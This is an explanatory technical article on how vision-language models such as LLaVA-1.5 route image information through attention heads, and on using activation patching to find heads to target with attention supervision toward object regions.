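# Using activation patching to locate attention heads in vision-language models and supervising their attention toward object regions

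## How a vision-language model reads an image through its attention heads

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes an image and text as input and produces text. VLMs caption photographs and answer questions about documents, and robotics researchers extend them into vision-language-action models (VLAs), which output robot movements. Almost all of these models are transformers, which are stacks of layers containing units called attention heads that copy information from some positions of the input to others. Activation patching, which swaps internal activations between two runs of a model, can identify the heads that an answer depends on. Attention supervision then adds a term to the training loss that pushes those heads to attend to the image region containing an object. The heads may well learn to attend to the right region without the answers changing. Following one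 question through a model from pixels to answer helps show why.

### From pixels to visual tokens

Suppose we give LLaVA-1.5 a photograph of a beach with a red kite in the sky and ask, "What colour is the kite?" LLaVA-1.5 is an open VLM that Liu, Li and colleagues presented in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023). Newer models are far more capable, but LLaVA-1.5 is simple, and much of the research on attention in VLMs still uses it. It consists of a vision encoder, a projector and a language model.

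A preprocessing step resizes the photograph to 336 by 336 pixels and cuts it into square patches 14 pixels wide, giving a 24 by 24 grid of 576 patches. The encoder, a transformer pretrained to match images with captions, turns each patch into a vector. Inside the encoder every patch can attend to every other, so the vector for a patch on the kite's tail carries some information about the sky behind it. The projector, a small two-layer network, then maps each vector into the space of the language model's word embeddings, producing 576 visual tokens. Models that accept larger images use more tokens. *Don't Ask the LLM* (2026) works with up to five groups of 576 per image, or 2,880 tokens.

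The language model receives one sequence, usually ordered as system prompt, visual tokens, and question (Esmaeilkhani and Latecki, *Direct Visual Grounding by Directing Attention of Visual Tokens*, 2025). Each position can attend only to itself and to earlier positions. Since the question comes after the image, the visual tokens can't contain any information about it. At each layer, a given photograph therefore produces the same 576 vectors whatever the user asks. The model can select the visual information relevant to the question only at the text positions that follow the image.

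The final layer uses the vector at the last position to compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The model outputs one token ("Red"), appends it to the sequence and repeats the process. Attention therefore has to move information about the kite's colour from the visual tokens to the last position, because no other operation in the network moves information between positions.

The encoder mixes information between tokens, so information about a kite need not stay in the tokens that cover it. Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*. They used photographs with one small target object, keeping only those where LLaVA-1.5 named the object correctly but failed once noise covered it. They then replaced chosen visual tokens with an average token and counted how many correct answers became wrong. Replacing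 the object's own tokens (about 13 on average) made 33% of answers to open questions such as "What is on the bed?" wrong. Also replacing the ring of neighbouring tokens, about 33 tokens in total, raised that to 87%, while replacing 40 random tokens made no answers wrong. Object information is therefore local but extends past the object's edge, so heads trained to attend only inside a tight mask around a kite may miss some of it.

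### What one head computes

Let $x_j$ be the vector at position $j$ as it enters a layer, and let $T$ be the last position. A head has four learned matrices. Three of them produce a query for the position that receives information, and a key and a value for each position that supplies it:

$$q = x_T W_Q, \qquad k_j = x_j W_K, \qquad v_j = x_j W_V$$

The head compares the query with every key and turns the scores into weights with a softmax, which makes them positive and makes them sum to one:

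$$a_j = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{i \le T} \exp(q \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d})}$$

Here $d$ is the length of the key vectors. The head's output is the weighted sum of the values, passed through the output matrix:

$$o = \Big(\sum_{j \le T} a_j v_j\Big) W_O$$

The layer adds $o$ and the outputs of its other heads to the vector at the last position. The same computation runs at every other position. The language model in the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 has 32 layers (*From One-to-One to Many-to-Many*, 2026) with 32 heads each, for a total of 1,024 heads.

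The weights $a_j$ determine where a head reads, and they depend only on the queries and keys. What the head writes also depends on the values and the output matrix, so a patch with a large weight can contribute little to the output. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a head puts weight 0.60 on a patch of blank sky and 0.10 on a patch of kite. If the sky's value has length 0.1 after the output matrix and the kite's has length 2, their contributions have lengths 0.06 and 0.20, so the kite contributes more despite its smaller weight. A head could also put all its weight on the kite but have a value matrix that passes on its shape and discards its colour.

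An attention map is the set of 576 weights $a_j$ on the visual tokens, laid out on the 24 by 24 grid and usually drawn as a heat map over the photograph. There is one for every head and every receiving position, so published maps are nearly always averages of some kind. To compare a map with an object, researchers first mark the object mask $M$, the visual tokens that an annotated outline or box covers. The head's attention share is then the fraction of its attention over all visual tokens $V$ that falls inside the mask:

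$$\text{attention share} = \frac{\sum_{j \in M} a_j}{\sum_{j \in V} a_j}$$

If the kite covers 23 of the 576 tokens, a head that spreads its attention evenly has an attention share of 0.04.

These maps vary greatly with depth. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that LLaVA-1.5 has almost uniform attention over the image in the first layer, little attention to the image in layers 6 to 11, and sparse attention concentrated on the relevant region from about layer 16 to layer 26. *SAGE* (2026) reports a compatible pattern, in which the early and final layers attend to nearly the same regions whatever the prompt, while the middle layers' attention changes with the prompt.

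The last position can get the kite's colour by attending to the kite in the image, or by copying it from the word "kite" in the question, which can also attend to the kite. When Neo and colleagues blocked the last position from attending to the object and its surroundings in every layer, LLaVA-1.5 kept about 67% of its performance on 100 questions. A head whose attention map misses the kite may still pass on information about it copied from another position.

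Some VLMs keep image features out of the text sequence. DeepMind's Flamingo (2022) and Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision (2024) insert separate cross-attention layers between the language model's ordinary layers. In these cross-attention layers, the queries come from text positions and the keys and values come only from the image. The equations are the same except that the softmax runs over image features alone, so the weights on the image always sum to one. In LLaVA-1.5, by contrast, each head divides its attention between visual and text tokens. Flamingo also compresses each image into a small fixed set of vectors before these layers, so its attention weights don't correspond to patches. Most work on attention heads in VLMs is on LLaVA-type models, and its results may not carry over to models with cross-attention layers.

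### Attention sinks

Transformers tend to put much of their attention on a few tokens that have little to do with the input's content, often the first token of the text. These tokens are called attention sinks, and the invented patch of blank sky plays the same role. A common explanation is that the softmax forces each head's attention weights to sum to one, and weight placed on a token with a near-zero value vector adds little to the head's output.

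Visual tokens can act as sinks too. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *See What You Are Told* that LLaVA-1.5 attends to the same irrelevant patches, mostly background, whatever word it is processing. The tokens for these patches have extreme activations in the same two dimensions as the sink at the start of the text. Blocking the text from attending to them barely changed performance, while blocking the same number of random visual tokens reduced it substantially.

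The effect is larger in more recent models. Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, counted a visual token as a sink if it lay outside the target object and received at least 100 times its even share of attention. In Qwen3-VL-8B, about four such tokens per image received 66% of the attention on the image. A sink's key points in the same direction as the text sink's key, and copying the text sink's key onto eight random visual tokens gave them over 90% of the attention on the image. In four of the models, the sinks received 29% to 77% of the attention on the image at the layer where they were strongest, but contributed only 3% to 16% of the attention output.

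In a more telling test, the researchers edited the keys so that the sinks no longer attracted attention. Before the edit, the most-attended visual token in those four models was never on the target object. Afterward, it was on the object in 16% to 72% of images, but accuracy changed by at most three points. The freed attention had gone back to the text sink, and none had gone to the object. When the researchers instead forced the freed attention onto the image, attention to the object rose by up to 2.6 times, but accuracy still did not change.

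This is hard to reconcile with the results of Kang and colleagues, who also moved attention from sinks to the rest of the image and reported better scores on every benchmark they tested. Most of the gains are small (62.0% to 63.5% for LLaVA-1.5-7B on GQA, a standard question-answering test), and the models are older. Their method changes only heads that already focus on image content, and the threshold for selecting those heads differs by type of task. Applying the method to all heads left the model unable to respond. The choice of heads may explain some of the disagreement, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to be sure.

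Some sinks do carry information. *To Sink or Not to Sink* (Luo, Fan and colleagues, 2025) found that sinks originating in the vision encoder hold coarse information about the whole scene. Models given only these sink tokens as visual input did well on questions about the general content of simple images, but removing the tokens helped on questions about local detail. The kite's colour is a local detail. Gemma-4 is also an exception. Most of its layers attend only within a limited window that does not reach back to the text sink, and Zhang and colleagues found that its visual sinks carry values of ordinary size and that removing them changes the output. Sinks also make a low attention share hard to interpret, because it can mean either that a head misses the kite or that it has a sink in the sky.

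### Language priors

A model can also answer the kite question without using the image, because its language model has processed a lot of text about kites and its training questions have typical answers. The term "language priors" refers to this reliance on a question's wording and memorised knowledge instead of the image. The problem is older than today's VLMs. *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (2017) describes systems that overwhelmingly answered "what color is …?" with "white". A year earlier, *Making the V in VQA Matter* (2016) had paired each question in a popular dataset with two similar images that require different answers, and every system tested on the new pairs did significantly worse.

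The evidence on current models is mixed, partly because researchers test two different things. Some test how models perform without the image. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026) gave six open models a set of ordinary benchmark questions. The models answered 40% to 69% correctly with the image and 5% to 9% without it, so they needed the image for those questions. Other researchers use images that conflict with the model's prior. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) showed leading models altered versions of familiar things, such as an Adidas-like logo with a fourth stripe, and asked them to count. Average accuracy was 17%. *CounterCount* (2026) studies the same conflict with features such as ears and wheels. A model can do badly without an image and still give the stereotyped answer when the image contradicts that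 answer.

### Two meanings of "grounded"

Researchers call a VLM "grounded" in two senses. They can mean that a head's attention map overlaps the object, so the attention share for the kite is high. They can also mean that the answer depends on the object, so recolouring only the kite from red to blue changes the answer from "Red" to "Blue".

Liu and colleagues used images in which people had marked the evidence for each answer. They found that the deeper layers of several VLMs attended more to the evidence than to the rest of the image even when the answer was wrong. Attention can therefore be grounded in the evidence when the answer is not, or at least not well enough. Testing directly whether an answer is grounded requires intervening on the model. *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) reports two such interventions, neither of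 which relies on attention maps. When the researchers cut a model's access to the image partway through an answer, accuracy fell if the cut came before the model had expressed the attribute in question. When they replaced the image's internal states with states for different content, the answers shifted toward that content.

Finding heads and then supervising them is meant to ground the model's answers in the image by grounding its attention. Activation patching selects heads that the answer already depends on, which is a better start than picking heads whose attention maps look good. The argument for supervising these heads is that ordinary training scores only the words, so "red" gets the same loss whether the model read the color from the kite or guessed it. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki argue on these grounds that next-token prediction is too weak and indirect a signal for directing attention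 to the right part of an image.

A loss on a head's attention weights acts on its queries and keys and on the layers below that feed them. It sends no gradient to the head's value and output matrices, so the loss can reach its minimum while the head's output stays the same, or changes in a way that later layers disregard in favour of the prior. Zhang and colleagues forced attention onto the object and showed that it can more than double with no gain in accuracy, but their model's weights were frozen. During attention supervision, the main loss keeps adjusting the value and output matrices and the later layers, so the network may learn to use what the redirected heads now copy from the object.

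## Running activation patching on image inputs

Attention supervision requires choosing which of LLaVA-1.5's 1,024 heads to supervise. Activation patching can rank them by how much the model's answer depends on each. Researchers developed the method on text-only language models, where it is also called causal tracing or interchange intervention. It is harder to use with images, because swapping one object in a photograph without altering anything else is much more difficult than swapping one word in a sentence.

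### The procedure

For the beach photograph, the procedure runs as follows.

1. Choose a question with a one-word answer, such as "Is the kite red or blue?", so that the scores for a single output token contain the whole answer.
2. Build pairs of inputs. The clean input is the photograph with the red kite, and the corrupted input is the same photograph with the kite recoloured blue. Keep only pairs where the model answers "red" on the clean image and "blue" on the corrupted one.
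3. Run the model on both inputs and save the output of every head at every position.
4. Run the model on the corrupted input again, but overwrite one head's output at a chosen set of positions with its value from the clean run. Later layers compute as usual from the altered state.
5. Score how far the answer has moved back toward "red".
6. Repeat for every head and every pair, and average each head's scores over the pairs.
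7. Rank the heads by their averages.

One patch takes three forward passes (runs of the network from input to output), as *PatchLens* (2026) explains for non-experts. The clean and corrupted runs can be reused for every head, so each additional head takes only one more pass.

Step 4 copies the head's whole output $o$, not just its attention weights. If recolouring the kite doesn't change a head's attention, the two saved outputs differ only because the values differ. A high score then means that the head carried the colour, but not that it attended to the kite or that moving more attention there would help.

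### Scoring a patch

The model computes each token's probability from a raw score called a logit. Researchers usually summarise a run by the logit difference between the right answer and a wrong one:

$$\Delta = \text{logit}(\text{right}) - \text{logit}(\text{wrong})$$

In all three runs, the right answer is the one that fits the clean image. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, define the effect of one patch, and the effect of the whole corruption, as

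$$\text{indirect effect} = \Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{corrupted}}, \qquad \text{total effect} = \Delta_{\text{clean}} - \Delta_{\text{corrupted}}$$

Dividing the indirect effect by the total effect gives a ratio that is 0 if the patch did nothing and 1 if it fully restored the clean answer. Suppose $\Delta$ is 3.0 on the red kite, −1.0 on the blue kite, and 0.2 on the blue kite with one head restored. The indirect effect is 0.2 − (−1.0) = 1.2, the total effect is 3.0 − (−1.0) = 4.0, and the ratio is 0.30. These values of $\Delta$ correspond to odds of 20 to 1 for "red" in the clean run, 2.7 to 1 for "blue" in the corrupted run, and 1.2 to 1 for "red" with the patch.

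The ratios of different heads don't add up to 1. Liu, Zhong and colleagues restored groups of components in five VLMs, where each component was a layer's whole attention block or its MLP (the small feed-forward network that follows attention). Restoring a group changed $\Delta$ by 7% to 69% of the sum of its components' separate effects, with a mean of 32%. The components carried much of the same information, so ten heads with a ratio of 0.10 each may together restore far less than the full answer.

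Averaging over pairs can also go wrong. If $\Delta$ barely differs between the clean and corrupted runs, the total effect is close to zero and the ratio can be huge even when the indirect effect is small. Dividing the average indirect effect by the average total effect avoids this. Including examples that the model gets wrong causes another problem. Liu, Zhong and colleagues asked about objects that were absent from the image and found a set of components with positive average effects when the model correctly answered "no" and negative ones when it answered "yes". They interpreted this as a change in what the components do, but some of it may follow from the definition, because $\Delta_{\text{clean}}$ is negative on a wrong answer and restoring clean activations should tend to pull $\Delta$ down toward it. Either way, pooling right and wrong answers would let the effects cancel.

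The choice of score affects which heads a sweep finds. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared several scores on GPT-2 small, using sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which the model should complete with "Mary". They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean over all heads. Earlier work had identified two heads that make the right answer less likely. Both were detected using the logit difference, but only one using the probability of "Mary". That probability was already only 0.03 in the corrupted run, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03, which was barely enough to count as a detection.

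Probabilities also exaggerate effects near the point where the answer changes. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Counting changed answers is even cruder. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) scores each component by the share of examples in which patching it changes the model's top answer. In the worked example, the patch moves $\Delta$ from −1.0 to 0.2, which counts as a changed answer. If the corrupted run had started at −1.5, the same effect of 1.2 would have moved $\Delta$ only to −0.3 and would not have counted.

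The logit difference $\Delta$ can also mislead, because a patch can raise it without restoring anything. The corrupted run usually assigns high probability to the wrong answer, so a patch that simply damages the model can raise $\Delta$ by lowering that answer's logit. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking the two logits separately, and they trust the logit difference most when the measures disagree.

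Scoring only one written form of the answer can also mean measuring a token the model is unlikely to output, because "blue", "Blue" and "blue" with a space in front can be different tokens. Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, took the highest logit among six written forms of each answer. For BLIP-2, an older VLM, this raised the average rank of the answer that matched the image from 170th to about 3rd in the vocabulary.

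### Restoring clean activations or inserting corrupted ones

We can also patch in the other direction, inserting a head's corrupted output into the clean run and checking whether the answer changes from "red" to "blue". Heimersheim and Nanda call this noising, and they call restoring a head's clean output in the corrupted run denoising. They stress that the two methods' results are not mirror images. Denoising is closer to a test of whether the head's clean output is sufficient to bring the answer back, while noising is closer to a test of whether that output is necessary to keep it.

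Suppose two heads both copy the kite's colour to the last position, and either one is enough for the right answer. Restoring either head in the corrupted run brings back "red", so a sweep in this direction finds both. A sweep that inserts corrupted outputs one head at a time finds neither, because the other head still supplies "red". If the model instead needs both heads, restoring one at a time does nothing, while corrupting either one breaks the answer. A researcher who runs only one direction can therefore miss heads that matter, and which ones depends on how the model combines their outputs, which nobody knows in advance.

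Transformers also contain backup heads, which do little in normal operation but take over when another head fails. In one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backups compensated for about 70% of the lost effect. At that rate, a head that contributes 1.2 to the logit difference would appear to contribute only 0.36 when we insert its corrupted output. Restoring clean outputs misses backup heads that were idle in the clean run, because they have no useful output to restore. If several heads carry the same information in the clean run, restoring also gives each of them full credit for it. Retraining one highly ranked head's attention might therefore not change the answer, because a duplicate still supplies the same information.

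Restoring a late head inserts an output saved from a run in which every earlier layer also processed the clean image. The head may therefore only be relaying "red" from the word "kite", where a head several layers earlier had put it. It would still rank high, although training it to look at the image may be pointless.

Ablation also tests whether a head is necessary, but setting the head's output to zero or an average removes everything the head does, so a head that helps keep the answer to a single word would look important for colour. Patching between images of a red and a blue kite avoids this problem because both runs share the one-word instruction. For the same reason, patching can only find heads whose output differs between the two inputs, so the results depend on how we corrupt the image.

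### Four ways to corrupt an image

Zhang and Nanda showed that the choice of corruption matters in the sentence about John and Mary. Three heads in GPT-2 small copy the right name to the output. When Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John", patching detected at most one of these heads, but when they changed the first two names instead, it detected all three under almost every method they tried. There are four main ways to corrupt an image.

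| Corruption | What changes in the beach photograph | What a high-scoring head carries | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise on visual tokens | Every visual token, at random | Anything in the image that the answer needs | The model never saw such inputs in training |
| Matched image | A different photograph, of a blue kite on a beach | The colour, and anything else that differs and affects the answer | Background and position are hard to control |
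| Inpainting the object away | Sky replaces the kite | The kite's presence | "What colour?" no longer has a natural wrong answer |
| Editing one attribute | Only the kite's colour | The colour | Misses heads that only locate the kite |

Adding noise is the easiest corruption to apply because it needs no second image. Liu, Zhong and colleagues added noise with three times the standard deviation of ordinary visual tokens, which reduced accuracy to chance. But later layers then receive vectors unlike any in training, so the corrupted run may differ from the clean one because the model is malfunctioning as well as because it lacks information.

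Zhang and Nanda found signs of this in GPT-2 small. On clean sentences, the heads that copy the name put an average attention weight of 0.58 on "Mary". When the researchers swapped one name for another, the heads still worked, attending to whichever name was now correct. When they added noise to the name instead, attention split almost evenly between the two names, 0.26 to 0.21. Restoring a group of earlier heads that direct the name-copying heads recovered the full logit difference after a swap (a ratio of 1.04) but only about half of it after noise (0.49). Noise also made one head that helps with the task look harmful. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative, and it comes from text, but the problem doesn't seem specific to text. If the noise is slightly weaker than researchers commonly use, a model can sometimes still recover the answer.

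Blanking out part of the image is similar to adding noise. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025) describes setting chosen visual tokens to zero, which at least confines the corruption to one region. But a vector of zeros isn't a normal visual token either, and the model hasn't learned to associate it with "no kite here".

Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2024), in *What Do VLMs NOTICE?*, proposed matched images as an alternative to noise. From labelled datasets, they took pairs of images whose labels differ in one element, such as a puppy lying on grass and a goat lying on grass. Both are real photographs, so the model handles them normally. But the grass, the lighting and the animal's position also differ. They argue that image encoders are robust to such changes. The logit difference also helps, since a difference in the grass affects the score only if it favours "puppy" over "goat"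 or the reverse. Position is a bigger problem when patching the visual tokens themselves, because the tokens that cover the puppy in one image may cover grass in the other.

Removing an object suits questions about whether the object is present or how many objects there are. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) does this with small vision transformers that count shapes in simple synthetic images. In one example, the clean image had four shapes and the corrupted image had one. Restoring the clean tokens for two shapes raised the count to 3 in the middle layers, but the effect faded in later layers, and restoring the tokens for three shapes never raised the count to 4. Photographs need an inpainting model to fill the gap convincingly. Golovanevsky and colleagues used Stable Diffusion for inpainting, though they replaced parts of an image rather than erasing them. The patching results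 for whole layers closely resembled those from their matched photographs, but some of the inpainted images had faults such as hands with extra fingers.

Wang, Hu and Jiang (2025) argue in *V-SEAM* that matched and generated images change too much, so they edit only the region that a question is about. A language model proposes a substitution such as "red" to "green", a segmentation model outlines the object, and an image editor repaints it. They inspected the results by hand and discarded about 10% because the edit had failed or spilled outside the target. They then kept only the cases where the vision-language model answered correctly on the original image and wrongly on the edited one.

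Of the four methods, this one best isolates the object's colour. Because the rest of the image stays in place, position 300 shows the same piece of sky in both runs, and we can patch visual tokens as well as heads. The encoder still spreads some of the new colour into neighbouring tokens, so the corruption is a little wider than the object mask. The final filter also removes every image for which the model would have answered "red" whatever the kite's colour. Attention supervision is supposed to fix those answers, but the sweep finds heads only from cases where the model was already using the image.

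We can also change the prompt and keep the image fixed. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* uses one image with an unusual colour and two prompts, one asking what the image shows and the other asking what is normally true. Patching between the two runs identifies the components that determine whether the model answers from the image or from prior knowledge. These need not be the heads that read the colour from the image, since the colour is the same in both runs.

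### NOTICE and the choice of position

Golovanevsky and colleagues used their matched pairs in a pipeline called NOTICE. They applied it to LLaVA-1.5-7B and to BLIP, a smaller VLM from 2022 whose text encoder receives image information through cross-attention layers. The three tasks were naming the subject, verb or object in a scene, identifying an object's state (such as whether a building is modern or ancient), and recognizing facial expressions. Every question offered two options, as in "Is this person feeling happy or angry?" For each task, they selected 500 examples that BLIP answered correctly, half with the correct option first.

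Golovanevsky and colleagues corrupted either the image or the text, never both. To corrupt the text, they replaced both options with wrong ones of the same length from another example. They first patched whole attention blocks and MLPs. In BLIP, corrupting the image with a matched image identified the middle layers as important, while corrupting it with noise identified only the last MLP. They count this against noise because earlier studies of transformers had also found the middle layers important. This argument is reasonable but not decisive, because nobody knows which of BLIP's layers really matter for these tasks.

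To patch individual heads, they had to choose a token position. In BLIP, patching the correct option's own token, such as "puppy" in the question, worked well. When they did the same in LLaVA, the largest average effect of any head was only 0.016, and no head stood out across tasks. They then patched the label that opens the assistant's turn at the end of the prompt, where LLaVA begins its answer, and some heads had average effects as high as 0.4.

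Token order probably explains the difference. A head's output at the word "puppy" can affect the answer only if later heads carry it to the end of the prompt, and in the corrupted run those later positions can still attend to the goat. A head's output at the last position is used directly to compute the answer. A researcher who patched only at the option word would have concluded that none of LLaVA's attention heads mattered for these questions.

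Golovanevsky and colleagues called a head universal if its effect was consistently at least two standard deviations above average across the tasks. In LLaVA, they found seven such heads that mattered whether the image or the text was corrupted (an appendix counts six). Another twelve, all in layers 14 to 20, mattered only when the image was corrupted, and two mattered only when the text was corrupted. BLIP had one head of each type.

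Golovanevsky and colleagues then looked at attention maps. The BLIP head identified under both kinds of corruption linked words to the right part of the image, and for facial expressions it linked the emotion to the mouth. The BLIP head identified only under image corruption mostly attended away from the object. The seven LLaVA heads showed neither pattern, but put less weight on the image's attention sinks and spread their attention evenly over the other patches. They concluded that cross-attention heads ground words in the image, while LLaVA's self-attention heads do not.

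The conclusion about LLaVA looks too strong because it is based on the seven heads, each of which had to matter even when the image stayed the same and only the text changed. A head that specialises in reading objects from the image would be more likely to appear among the twelve image-only heads. If the broader claim were right, it would be a problem for attention supervision in models like LLaVA, because the heads that patching selects would have no existing attention to objects to strengthen.

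### Which tokens carry the colour

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues looked at position more directly, using images that conflict with what a model expects, such as a blue banana. They ran each model on the blue banana and on an ordinary yellow one. They then replaced the blue-banana states at a single layer with the yellow-banana states and counted how often the answer changed from "blue" to "yellow". The states were the complete vectors passed between layers, not the outputs of individual heads. The team tested nine models, from 7 to 72 billion parameters, on 100 images each.

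| Positions patched | Answers that changed from the image's colour to the usual one |
|---|---|
| All tokens | 60% to 84% |
| Visual tokens only | 51% to 84% |
| Text tokens only | 0% to 2% |
| Last token only | 0% to 1% |

The result for all tokens can't show that the chosen layer causes the model's decision, although they take it as proof. Once every position at that layer holds its value from the yellow-banana run, everything after the layer is identical to that run, so the model has to give the same answer. This would happen at any layer. The figure falls short of 100% because some models had already answered "yellow" for the blue banana, or gave a third answer.

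Changing the text tokens alone had almost no effect, because the visual tokens still encoded a blue banana and later layers could read the colour from them again. So either most of the colour information had not yet left the visual tokens, or later layers could replace whatever had. This does not show that text tokens carry no visual information at any depth, though Nooralahzadeh and colleagues come close to saying so.

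Their results suggest that the depth of the patched layer matters. For each model, they chose the layer based on where the image's answer overtakes the expected one in the model's intermediate predictions. This crossover came 71% of the way through the network in Qwen2-VL-7B and 66% in InternVL2-8B, compared with 36% to 60% in the other seven models. Patching the visual tokens alone retained 70% of the effect in Qwen2-VL-7B and 81% in InternVL2-8B, but at least 97% in the others. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues attribute the difference to architecture and scale, but a simpler explanation may be that more of the colour information has already moved into the text tokens by a later layer.

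They also conclude that patching the last token, which is standard for text-only models, fails in VLMs. However, NOTICE found its largest effects in LLaVA at the last position, and *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* reports that particular heads at that position determine whether the model answers from the image or from prior knowledge. These findings seem to conflict, but the interventions differ. If the last token's complete state is replaced at a middle layer, every later head can still attend to the blue banana and restore "blue". NOTICE instead replaced the outputs of individual heads, including the later heads that read from the image. It also measured small shifts in the logits, whereas Nooralahzadeh and colleagues counted only changed answers. For finding heads, it is still sensible to patch their outputs at the last position first, and then at the words of the question.

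### Path patching

Ordinary patching shows that a head affects the answer but not how. A head in layer 15 that reads the kite's colour might write it directly to the output or pass it to a head in layer 22 that does. Path patching separates these routes by letting a patch affect only chosen downstream components. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) generalizes the idea into a framework for claims about which parts of a network produce a behaviour.

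*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), which traced the name-copying heads in GPT-2 small, gives a procedure that we can adapt to the kite example. We first save the activations from the clean and corrupted runs. Next, we run the model on the clean image with the layer-15 head set to its corrupted output and every other head held at its clean output, and record what the layer-22 head would compute from the input it receives. We then run the clean image again, changing only the layer-22 head to the recorded value. Any drop in the logit difference must come from the layer-15 head's effect on the layer-22 head without passing through another head in between. The effect can still pass through MLPs, because they recompute as normal.

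To measure a head's direct effect on the answer, we use the final state at the last position as the receiver instead of a later head. This would help with the relay problem. If a highly ranked late head loses most of its effect when we cut the route from an earlier head, the earlier head is the better candidate for supervision.

### What a full sweep costs

Patching each of LLaVA-1.5's 1,024 heads in turn for one pair of images takes 1,026 forward passes, including one clean run and one corrupted run. For 500 pairs, the total is 513,000 passes, and testing both directions roughly doubles it. Golovanevsky and colleagues report that each patching experiment on LLaVA took 90 to 96 hours on one consumer graphics card.

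These figures assume that we patch each head at one set of positions. Patching every head separately at each of some 600 positions would take over 600,000 passes for a single pair of inputs. Wang and colleagues avoided patching heads because it takes so many passes. They instead ablated each head by replacing its output with the average output of the other heads in its layer. Ablation takes fewer passes mostly because it treats all positions at once, which patching can also do. The number of passes grows even faster with path patching, since LLaVA-1.5 has 507,904 pairs of heads in which one is in an earlier layer than the other.

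The simplest way to reduce the number of runs is to start with coarse patching, as Heimersheim and Nanda advise. Patching each of the 32 attention layers as a whole and then the individual heads in the best five takes 192 patched runs per pair instead of 1,024. However, a layer with one helpful head and one harmful head can look unimportant because their effects cancel.

Attribution patching replaces most of the runs with a gradient. The gradient of $\Delta$ with respect to a head's output tells us how much $\Delta$ would change for a very small change in that output. Multiplying it by the actual difference between the clean and corrupted outputs estimates the indirect effect:

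$$\text{indirect effect} \approx \left(o_{\text{clean}} - o_{\text{corrupted}}\right) \cdot \frac{\partial \Delta}{\partial o}$$

With the gradient taken in the corrupted run, two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to estimate the effect of patching each of the 1,024 heads. But the estimate assumes that the network responds linearly. Suppose a later head already puts nearly all its attention on one image patch. A small change to its query hardly changes the softmax, so the gradient through that softmax is close to zero, even though swapping in an earlier head's full clean output might move the attention to a different image patch.

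Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, tested attribution patching on language models. It outperformed the other fast approximations they tried, but it missed a significant number of important components because of two kinds of failure. They proposed a correction for each and a way to bound the probability that important components remain undetected. One compromise is to shortlist perhaps 100 heads by gradient and patch those exactly, which takes about a tenth as many forward passes as a full sweep. Exact patching will reveal shortlisted heads whose effects the gradient overestimated, but it can't recover heads left off the shortlist.

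## Which heads patching has found to matter

Several research groups have run sweeps like these on photographs, for tasks ranging from drawing a box around an object to answering a question with a false premise. Most report that a small share of the heads has most of the effect. But the important heads differ between tasks, and it is much less clear whether they attend to the object.

### Naming an object and locating it

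Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026), in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, compared how models name an object with how they locate it by outputting the coordinates of a box around it. They tested the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-1.5 and the 8-billion-parameter version of InternVL-3.5, a newer model that processes each image as a thumbnail plus several high-resolution tiles. The photographs came from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes with outlined objects. For each photograph, the researchers used an inpainting model to make a copy with one object replaced by background. They kept 2,248 objects that all three models recognised in the original and missed in the copy.

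They first checked that both tasks depend on the object's own visual tokens. Replacing those tokens (about 8% of the image in LLaVA) with an average token reduced LLaVA-7B's locating score from 35% to 6% and its naming score from 58% to 19%. Replacing the same number of random tokens lowered each score by less than two points. Replacing the object's tokens in InternVL reduced its locating score from 73% to 11% and its naming score from 83% to 33%.

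Shuffling the tokens within the object had no effect on LLaVA-7B's boxes. Schaumlöffel and colleagues concluded that the object's tokens form a container that sets the size of the box, and that their arrangement hardly matters. But the same shuffle cut InternVL's score from 73% to 38%, so the conclusion fits LLaVA much better.

*Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models* next used attention knockout, which blocks a layer from attending to chosen tokens. The experiment stopped every token after the image from attending to the object's tokens, four layers at a time. This impaired naming most in the early to middle layers of LLaVA and in the middle to late layers of InternVL. In the paper's supplement, blocking one layer at a time left naming largely intact, which suggests that the models gather an object's identity over several layers.

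The sweep over heads used 50 pairs of images. They copied each head's output at the prompt tokens from the run on the original image into the run on the inpainted copy. To test naming, they switched from asking for a list of objects, which gave noisy scores, to a yes/no question such as "Is there a motorcycle in the image?" The heads they call classification heads are therefore, strictly, heads that help detect whether a named object is present.

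The heads with measurable effects were mostly in layers 11 to 16 of LLaVA and layers 16 to 22 of InternVL. The ranges are closer relative to each network's depth. LLaVA-7B's language model has 32 layers, so its range runs from 34% to 50% of the way through, while InternVL-3.5's has 36, so its range runs from 44% to 61%.

The two tasks shared two of their ten highest-ranked heads in LLaVA and one in InternVL. Among their top 50, they shared 20 in LLaVA-7B, 15 in LLaVA-13B and 18 in InternVL. Schaumlöffel and colleagues call the two sets largely distinct. The overlap of 20 in LLaVA-7B is still far above the two or three heads that two random sets of 50 would share if drawn from all 1,024. But two random sets of 50 drawn from the 192 heads in layers 11 to 16 would share about 13, so much of the overlap could arise because both tasks use the same layers.

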